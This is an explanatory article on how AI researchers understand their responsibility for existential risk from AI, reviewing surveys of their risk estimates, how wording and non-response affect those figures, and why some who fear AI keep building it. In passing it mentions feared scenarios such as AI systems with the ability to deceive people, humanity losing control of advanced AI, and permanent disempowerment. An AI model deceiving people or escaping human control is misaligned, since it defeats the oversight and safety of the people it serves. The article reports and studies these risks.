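# How AI researchers see their own responsibility for AI risk, and why many who fear it keep building

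## What it means for a researcher to be responsible for AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study and build computer systems that do things that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, planning and proving theorems. Many think these systems carry an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Many of those who think so keep making the systems more capable. For more than a decade, survey teams have asked researchers how large they think the risk is, and some have also asked whom they hold responsible for what AI does. Interviewers, journalists and psychologists have gathered other evidence of how researchers who fear the risk but keep building see their part in it.

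It is puzzling that some researchers who fear AI keep working for the companies that build it. Evan Hubinger, for example, works at Anthropic, a frontier lab (one of the companies that build the most capable general AI models). He leads alignment science there, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In September 2026, while employed there, he wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He was answering Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the danger. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, says both men faced the same argument, that stopping would hand the lead to a less careful competitor. Hubinger found this a strong enough reason to keep working there, but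 Coxon did not.

Whether either man acted responsibly depends on which kind of responsibility is meant and on how his daily work affects the risk, so a probability cannot settle the question.

### Cause, blame, duty and liability

Calling a person "responsible" can mean at least four things. The simplest is causal contribution, which means that something the person did helped cause the outcome, in the same way that heavy rain is responsible for a flood. Backward-looking responsibility adds that the person is open to blame for harm already done. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent future harm. Legal accountability concerns what a court can impose, such as an order to compensate the victims.

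A researcher can be responsible in one of these senses without being responsible in the others. According to *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), Aristotle made moral responsibility depend on whether a person acted freely and understood what they were doing. A university researcher who published a better training method in 2014 may have contributed to every large model since then without deserving blame for any of them, because she could not have known where the method would lead. A researcher who publicly puts the risk at one in ten does not have that excuse. In law, a defendant under strict liability pays without having been at fault, and an employer under vicarious liability pays for what an employee did. An engineer at a frontier lab could therefore deserve blame while only the company owes damages. A duty can also fall on someone who caused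 nothing, such as a colleague who notices a dangerous flaw and is the only person in a position to report it.

Existential risk gives more weight to the forward-looking sense of responsibility. Blame and compensation normally follow the harm, but after an extinction nobody would be left to blame or compensate, so most of what responsibility can achieve must come beforehand. One can still blame people in advance for taking the gamble, much as one blames a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), a long-standing critic of the frontier labs, uses the forward-looking sense in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He argues that whoever takes on building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, also takes on a responsibility to "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". Individual researchers have more modest means. In *Ethics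 and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues write that researchers influence how society governs AI through their work, their advocacy and their choice of employer.

Lima and colleagues tested whether ordinary people distinguish between senses of responsibility in two experiments with 200 participants each. Participants read short cases, adapted from real bail decisions in Florida, in which either a human or an AI system advised on bail or decided it. They then rated statements that each isolated one of eight notions of responsibility. Ratings of duties, tasks, authority and competence clustered together, as did ratings of blame, praise, liability and causation. Participants assigned duties more to humans than to AI systems, but spread cause, blame and liability about equally between the two. The participants were members of the public judging bail cases,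 so the result does not show how AI researchers think about catastrophe. It does give reason to expect that answers to a question built on the single word "responsible" will reflect at least two different attitudes.

In 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers how far they agreed that the creators of AI systems "should be held responsible for the real-world impacts of those systems", and two thirds agreed (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). For each sense of responsibility, the table gives a paraphrase of the statement Lima and colleagues used to isolate it, and what agreeing with the UCL statement would mean if the respondent had that sense in mind.

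| Sense | Statement in the bail study | Meaning of a "yes" to the UCL question |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | The agent's decision led to the outcome | What creators decide shapes what AI does in the world, and people should recognize this |
| Backward-looking responsibility | The agent deserves blame for violating the defendant's rights | Creators deserve blame when their systems do harm |
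| Forward-looking responsibility | The agent should make sure that the defendant's rights are safe | Creators have a duty to prevent harm before it happens |
| Legal accountability | The agent should compensate the people harmed | Creators should pay damages |

The question also leaves open who "the people who create AI systems" are. A respondent may picture a chief executive, the engineers who trained a particular model, or everyone who published a method that the model uses. A computer vision specialist at a university can agree wholeheartedly while thinking only of other people. O'Donovan and colleagues took the answers as a sign that researchers want to take responsibility, but the wording supports the weaker conclusion that most respondents think somebody involved in building AI should answer for the results. O'Donovan's team also warns that respondents will have understood the terms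 differently, and sees some evidence of a division of moral labour, with scientists answering for the research and society for its uses. The team's earlier summary of the survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists a disagreement between researchers and the public over who should be responsible for the *safe use* of AI. That phrase refers much more clearly to a duty, and it concerns a different stage in a system's life.

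### Capabilities work and safety work

What a researcher contributes to the risk depends on the kind of work they do. Capabilities work is research or engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more, while safety work is meant to make them less likely to cause harm. Coxon worked on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, which is a clear case of capabilities work. Hubinger, who posts as evhub, works on safety. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most current language models to be fairly well aligned but explained why he remained very worried about later ones.

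Both definitions are based on the research's purpose, as is the one in the largest series of surveys on the subject, which the research project AI Impacts runs. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents to count as safety research any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving capabilities. Reductions in risk that come simply from making systems more capable did not count.

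The condition matters because the effects of research often differ from its purpose. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes a model less likely to give dangerous advice but also turns a raw predictor of text into a product that people will pay for. Tools for inspecting the inside of a model can expose a hidden fault or help an engineer make the next model better. Joe Carlsmith spent years investigating the dangers of advanced AI at the funder Open Philanthropy. He then joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). A steadier character may well make a model safer, and it surely makes the model easier to sell.

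Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic go further and deny that improving capabilities conflicts with improving safety at all. According to Nolan, they say more powerful models also follow users' intentions better most of the time, though the consequences can be worse when they don't. If they are right, much capabilities work would also count as safety work when classified by its effects. Classifying work by its purpose avoids having to settle that dispute first, but relies largely on what researchers say they are trying to do. Either method requires a description of the work itself, because a job title or an employer's name isn't enough to classify it.

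### Who counts as an AI researcher

Surveys of "AI researchers" have sampled several different groups. The AI Impacts series samples authors at leading publication venues. In 2023 the team wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at five large conferences or in one journal, around 20,000 people according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, and 2,778 took part. Other waves were smaller. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 results and lists 352 respondents for 2016 and 738 for 2022. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two top conferences. Few of these people specialize in safety. In the 2023 wave, about 10% said they had a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and AI Impacts treats that figure as a rough upper limit on the share who specialize in safety.

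O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a broader group, including scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. They identified 165,226 people who had written papers between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. They invited 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations, so the results mainly describe academics.

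Frontier lab staff are much harder to find in such data. They can appear among conference or arXiv authors only if they publish, and a broad category such as "industry" groups them with people at all other kinds of companies. Panels of AI risk specialists include few of them. Of the 272 experts behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nine worked at a frontier AI company, 4% of those who gave their type of employer. O'Donovan and colleagues expect access to get worse as research moves into companies with an interest in secrecy. Outsiders learn about opinion inside the labs mostly from employees who choose to speak.

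Public debate tends to treat these groups as one. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, observes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that many of the people who warn of doom also research and build the systems, and contrasts their prominence with the survey's picture of the wider field. Survey answers can depend heavily on which group is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median probability of catastrophe about ten times the one AI Impacts respondents gave to a nearly identical question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to small changes in wording, a different answer format and the two years between the surveys.

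Differences found within one group of AI researchers do not always hold in another. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the more senior an AI developer's employees are, the more concerned they are. Among conference and journal authors, Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the risk people stated. Both may be true. Rising through a frontier lab brings access to unreleased models and company strategy, which a long publication record does not. Marks was also giving one insider's impression, while Grace and colleagues had thousands of answers. In the UCL data, researchers in firms agreed more often than others that the public worries too much about AI, but this may not reflect opinion at the frontier labs, since Marks's account points the other way.

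Fear of AI may also affect who works at frontier labs, which is a further reason for caution. People who fear AI may avoid these labs, or leave them as Coxon did, while others join because of the same fear, hoping to make the technology safer from inside. A survey of university authors cannot show which effect is larger. University and frontier lab researchers also differ in how directly their work bears on the risk. An academic who classifies medical images can say that creators should answer for their systems with little consequence for her own work, but for someone training a frontier model, the same principle may call into question whether to do the job at all.

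### Two measurements of the same person

To show a gap between the risk that researchers state and the capabilities work they continue to do, a study must measure both in the same people. Separate percentages for the whole field are not enough. Suppose that 40% of researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and that 70% do capabilities work. At least 10% of the field must be in both groups, because 40 and 70 add up to 110, and as much as 40% could be. The worried could therefore make up anywhere from one in seven to more than half of those doing capabilities work. Grace and colleagues did ask respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, but an area such as computer vision includes both capabilities and safety work.

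The two measurements also have to refer to the same time. Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, but he is an example of the gap only for the part of that time when he already held the view that led him to resign. Hubinger's statement drew attention, but he is not strictly an example, because the work he continues to do is safety work. His case raises the related question of whether safety work inside a frontier lab lowers the risk or helps the company move faster.

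Most of the available evidence measures either what researchers believe or what they do, or bears on the link between the two. Surveys of researchers' probability estimates measure beliefs. Surveys about blame, refusing work and speaking out measure attitudes and intentions, which people may not act on. Interviews can record both a person's beliefs and their job, but they usually cover few people. Resigning, signing an open letter and deciding to stay are conduct, but the people who explain these choices in public are rarely typical. The arguments that researchers publish for continuing give their reasons, which they may have formed before or after deciding. Psychological experiments test mechanisms that could weaken the link between belief and conduct, such as moral disengagement, in which people switch off self-blame while doing what their own standards condemn, but the participants are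 seldom AI researchers. Studies of engineers in large organizations, and of life scientists whose well-meant research others could use to cause serious harm, show what people in comparable positions have done.

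## Surveys of how likely researchers think catastrophe is

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity, and the median answer was 5%. The following summer, the UCL team asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. These results give different impressions of how alarmed the field is, but both can be accurate, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe may still worry more about something else.

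### The probability of an extremely bad outcome

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts sent survey invitations to a random half of the people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023 it invited authors from more venues and paid each participant $50. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI's dangers would have no special reason to take part. Grace and colleagues' 2025 article covers these two waves and compares them with 2016, but leaves out the 2024 wave. Its figures are therefore dated, and the newest are from less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

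For the main question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist one day. Grace and colleagues use this term for machines that can do every task, without help, better and at lower cost than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". An answer of 5% for "extremely bad" means a 5% chance of that outcome if HLMI ever exists, with no date specified. Someone who thought HLMI would never exist could therefore still give a high number.

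An extremely bad outcome need not be extinction, so each respondent also received one of three more direct questions. In the basic version, respondents estimated the probability that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. In another, the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the basic version.

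| Question in the 2023 wave | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact, supposing HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The wording of the question clearly affects the answers. Respondents gave higher numbers for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one of the ways the second could happen. But on every version, a large minority or a slim majority put the chance at one in ten or more. Adding a limit of 100 years lowered that share only from 47% to 41%, which suggests that most of these people were not thinking of a remote future.

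The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, ChatGPT was released, two prominent open letters warned about AI, and the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet respondents as a group did not become more afraid. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. The 2023 survey drew on more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at NeurIPS and ICML answered much as the full sample did.

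The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% in both universities and industry. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America. The median was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the matter and 5% among those who had thought little about it. People may think a lot about a danger because they already fear it, as Grace and colleagues point out about a similar result, so this difference doesn't show that reflection makes researchers more worried.

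Many researchers who see a substantial risk of catastrophe are still optimistic overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents were net optimists, who thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. Even so, 48% of the net optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. These optimists made up about a third of all respondents, and over half of the 58% who put the chance that high. Similarly, 59% of net pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

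These optimists can believe that AI poses a serious risk and keep doing capabilities work without contradicting themselves. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and make most people richer has a reason to keep building it, even if they think it could kill everyone. That reason may not be good enough, since the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it, but it follows from what the researcher believes. A study that recorded only the probability of extinction would miss it.

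Grace and colleagues also asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so a careful developer would not fall behind a careless one. Slower progress was preferred by 35%, the current speed by 27% and faster progress by 39% (figures are rounded). Only 5% chose "much slower". Fear of losing a race therefore cannot fully explain why so few conference authors wanted a sharp slowdown in 2023, since many of them did not think one would help.

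Other groups have given lower probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, conference authors gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record, put it at 0.38%. The tournament question covered only extinction, not disempowerment, which may explain part of the difference. They cite another survey, also from 2022, in which 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

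### The greatest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They offered no payment, wrote only in English and sent two reminders. Of the nearly 100,000 people they contacted, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed the answers of those who finished and also consented. Respondents worked in 92 countries, a quarter of them in the United States. Compared with the AI Impacts sample, their sample includes more people who use AI as a tool and spend little time on how the most capable systems work.

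The team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team refined them. They then coded all the answers by hand, giving each up to three codes. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, or about 126, compared with 5.1% for hype.

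The figure for existential risk depends partly on how the coders defined their categories. They put 4.0% of answers under alignment and control, which covers whether AI acts on human values and stays under human control, 2.0% under advanced AI, and 1.0% under disempowerment. Some of these respondents may have had the same fear in mind as those under existential risk. One feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems grow more capable. The four categories together make up at most 10.4% of the answers, and less if some answers carried more than one of these codes. That is about three times the published figure, but about nine in ten respondents still named something else.

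Of the UCL respondents, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or roughly equal the risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. The British public was less sure in a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey, in which 57% thought the benefits at least equal to the risks and 28% thought the risks greater.

The 87% combines people who are enthusiastic about AI with people who see neither its benefits nor its risks as clearly greater, and it doesn't show how large either group thinks the risks are. Someone who sees little risk and little benefit can give the same answer as someone who sees a great deal of both. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, that separates these views. In that survey, Bao and colleagues classed 40.9% of the scientists as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. This fits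 the AI Impacts data, in which many respondents gave substantial probabilities to both very good and very bad outcomes.

### How both results can be true

The UCL team's figure of 3.4% is the share of respondents who put existential risk first, and the share who worry about it could be far larger. For example, a researcher who gives extinction a probability of 5% and is almost certain that AI will fill the next election with false information could honestly answer "5%" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to the UCL team. The UCL team would have no way of knowing whether extinction was second on her list or tenth.

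AI Impacts' own data show the same contrast. In the 2023 wave, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by the share of respondents who chose "extreme concern", a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh. These respondents came from the same pool of conference authors whose median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5% or 10%, so the difference between the UCL and AI Impacts results cannot come only from having asked different people.

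A second difference between the questions is that AI Impacts told everyone to suppose HLMI would be built before judging its overall impact, whereas the UCL respondents could take their own view of the future. Only 51% of them agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, is inevitable. Those who doubt it will ever exist have little reason to worry about it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The difference goes in the expected direction, but even 5% is a very small share, so doubts about AGI explain only a little of the contrast.

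It is harder to explain why anyone would not rank a 5% chance of extinction as their top worry. With about eight billion people alive, it amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone predicts from biased hiring software or the loss of privacy. Respondents who ranked their worries by expected harm would put extinction first, but most evidently do not rank them that way. They may give more weight to harms that are already happening or that they feel able to do something about. Or they may not hold the 5% very firmly, since people asked for a number about something they have seldom considered can give one that has no effect on how they think or work.

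Another part of the AI Impacts survey provides some evidence for this. Grace and colleagues gave respondents a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a highly advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. But 70% said society as a whole should give AI safety research a higher priority than it does now, up from 49% in 2016. Many researchers seem to think the danger is real and important, but that someone else should work on it or that the work can wait.

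The two teams disagree about which kinds of questions are worth asking. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They add that an organization focused on existential risk runs the AI Impacts series, and that its questions don't allow for other ways of thinking about risk. Karanam values the UCL answers for showing how people close to the technology see its risks now, and doesn't claim that they predict the future.

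This criticism is partly fair, since Grace and colleagues themselves say that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting. But even poor forecasts are useful here, because they show what researchers believe, which a reader needs to know to judge whether researchers are acting against their own beliefs. A list of top worries doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe is. Karanam also goes too far when she writes that the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about an existential threat, because the open question asked for only one worry and respondents may have had others.

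### People who specialize in AI risk

Surveys of people who work on AI risk professionally produce much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, all attending the same summit on the subject, put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The median answer to the closest AI Impacts question, which asked about the next 100 years, was 5%. Most of this difference probably comes from who was surveyed. People who think the danger is small rarely make a career of preventing it, and few of those who do would be invited to an event for leaders in the field. The results also include only attendees who agreed to have their answers published. These estimates are therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

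The largest recent panel of specialists had a broader membership and answered a different question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see the others' answers and reasons between rounds. It ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The organizers invited people from their own database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let others volunteer. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, so policy advisers and risk managers could take part alongside technical researchers.

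The organizers divided AI risk into 24 types, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each type, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm from 2025 to 2030, ranging from negligible to catastrophic. A harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 types. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to deceive people, attack computer networks or help design weapons. AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%.

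These numbers cover much less extreme outcomes than the AI Impacts medians, although they look far more alarming, especially over only five years. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, though it would come nowhere near extinction. Forecasting tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. Adding up the probabilities of the 18 risks would not give the chance that at least one of them happens, because a single event, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, could fall under several headings. The experts did not estimate that combined chance. They may also have given high ratings to the risks they had chosen to specialize in.

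The same panel's priorities again differed from its estimates of harm. After rating risks in their own areas, all the experts chose the three that concerned them most from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI or unsafe use of it ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth for severity. The two rankings come from partly different raters, since experts rated severity in their own areas but could choose any risk as a concern.

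The experts also estimated the risks on the assumption that companies and governments make practical, affordable efforts to reduce them. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. For competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race to release systems before they are safe, it fell from about 17% to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The organizers deliberately left the efforts vague, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies, and the highest estimates had the most room to fall. Even so, the panel regarded much of the danger as preventable.

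## How wording, non-response and averages limit the survey figures

The survey evidence that researchers build what they fear depends on three assumptions, each open to doubt. Respondents must have meant roughly the numbers they gave, they must resemble the many colleagues who did not answer, and the worried ones must include people who do capabilities work.

### Percentages and odds

The strongest reason to doubt the numbers themselves comes from a survey of several hundred members of the public, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran alongside its 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters. FRI recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, described the results in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Asked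 for percentages, respondents gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. FRI then went back to the same people and showed them eight or ten unlikely events with known odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

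The first of these changes is a factor of 750,000. In expected deaths, it is the difference between 400 million and about 530.

FRI changed both the form of the answer and the examples at once, so the test does not show which mattered more. The lower figures may not reflect what people believed either. In a follow-up, FRI removed the least likely events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. Karger thinks they may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or may just have wanted to say the risk was very low. People also use percentages loosely. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

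Nobody knows how far the result applies to AI researchers. The people surveyed were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to FRI's Bridget Williams. In 2024 Karger said FRI had not yet tried the test on experts or superforecasters. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) used the 2022 result to argue that wording can badly distort such surveys. Connacher Murphy of FRI replied in November 2025 that the institute was including tests of framing in its new panel of AI experts.

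In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee predicted a smaller effect among the tournament's experts because most already had considered views. Another commenter replied that the effect could be a hundred times smaller and still change the estimates enormously. The employee's reason also applies poorly to conference authors, few of whom have thought much about the subject. A better reason to expect a smaller effect among them is their training in mathematics, which Grace and colleagues mention.

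AI Impacts gives further reasons to take the 5% at face value. Someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. But FRI's respondents gave a median of 5% before they gave 1 in 15 million, so either they changed their minds or people sometimes write 5% when they mean something tiny. A better argument is that many AI researchers gave 10% or much more, and it would be strange if all of those answers were also failed attempts to write a tiny number.

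Wording affects how AI researchers answer. The forecast of 2047 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence came from asking about every *task*. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about every *occupation*, the forecast was 2116. On the task question, respondents who were given a probability and asked for a date put an even chance 17 years away, while those given dates and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Answers to the extinction questions varied much less, with medians of 5% or 10% in every version. But every version asked for a percentage, so the results don't show how the same people would have answered in odds.

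This uncertainty affects how wide the gap is between researchers' stated fears and their work. A researcher who writes "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" may see no conflict between that answer and continuing to work on AI, though an answer of 30% is harder to interpret that way.

### The people who did not answer

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of the recipients answered at least one question. Suppose 100 researchers receive an invitation, 15 reply, and six of those 15 (40%) put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The share in the whole group could then be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 85 agrees with them, to 91%, if all 85 do. The survey results can't narrow that range without further assumptions.

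Both ends of the range would require very unusual patterns of reply. The true share would be 6% only if every worried researcher replied and fewer than one in ten of the others did, and 91% only if every unworried researcher replied and almost none of the worried ones did. For more realistic cases, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the worried share of respondents and worried people are *r* times as likely to reply as others. If *s* is 40%, the true share is 18% when *r* is 3 and 31% when *r* is 1.5. It is 50% if unworried people are 1.5 times as likely to reply.

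The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument in the comments on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post by Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys. He thought it implausible that worried and unworried researchers differed threefold in their response rates, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The largest differences in response between demographic groups, such as junior and senior authors, were about 1.5 to 1. He therefore guessed that a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%. His guess is a judgement, since differences between demographic groups don't measure differences between worried and unworried researchers, but it is far more plausible than either extreme.

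AI Impacts also looked up details of many people who had not responded. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower response rate makes the field look slightly less worried than it is. These comparisons can correct for gender and education, but not for differences of opinion between people who responded and otherwise similar people who did not.

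Some evidence bears on whether people's opinions affected who responded. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything. They could see up to three pages of questions, the third of which mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, the share putting it at 10% or more would have fallen only from 38% to about 32%. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment was the same among those who had thought little about the subject, so it does not depend on people who took the survey out of fear.

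One commenter on Grace's post objected that some leading medical journals want response rates above 60%. The commenter suspected that unconcerned researchers had not responded, and suggested offering $100 each to a smaller random sample. Grace replied that her team had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". In her team's 2023 trial, however, offering $50 raised the rate substantially compared with offering nothing. AI Impacts notes that surveys with very large mailing lists usually get response rates of around 10%. But a normal response rate does not prevent bias if the people who usually ignore surveys think differently from those who answer.

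The UCL survey has a lower response rate than its published figure suggests. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, the share of invited people who started the survey. Their results use answers from 4,260 of the 99,516 people invited, or 4.3%. The table compares both surveys on the same basis, except that the AI Impacts percentages leave out invitations that bounced.

| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
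|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the results | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

Only 4.3% of the people invited to the UCL survey responded, and two thirds of those who did would hold AI's creators responsible. The share of everyone invited who holds that view could therefore be anywhere between 3% and 99%. As with the AI Impacts survey, the true figure is very unlikely to be near either end, but O'Donovan and colleagues provide less evidence to narrow the range. They did not pay respondents, they acknowledge that some self-selection is likely, and they report no comparison with people who did not respond. Researchers who care about the social effects of AI may well be more willing to answer an unpaid survey, which would make the field look more willing to accept responsibility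 than it is.

### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. He said many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at everything, so that almost any answer could be made to sound alarming. He also doubted that respondents had analysed the risks carefully, since nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it. He complained that the survey asked respondents to speculate about extinction without saying how it would happen, and that such talk distracts from more urgent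 problems.

Dietterich is right about the question on long-run effects, but the three questions about extinction or disempowerment required no such assumption, and their answers were as high or higher. The version that named a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI, also partly meets van Erven's objection. "Inability to control" is still vague, but adding it made the question more specific and raised the answers.

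Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, such as FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency. She had ignored her invitation to the survey because she rarely answers requests for work from strangers, and she suspected that those who do answer are more junior. A surplus of junior authors would probably not change the risk figures much, because the figures varied little with seniority. Leaving out ethics conferences is a more serious limitation when judging what the whole field thinks, since people who study present harms may well rank the dangers differently.

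Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. Writing for AI Impacts, she adds that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder. Much of the money, about $100,000, went on paying respondents to reduce bias, which anyone who wanted a biased result would have little reason to do. The funders' interests more plausibly explain why the survey asks about extinction at all than why so many respondents answered 5% or more.

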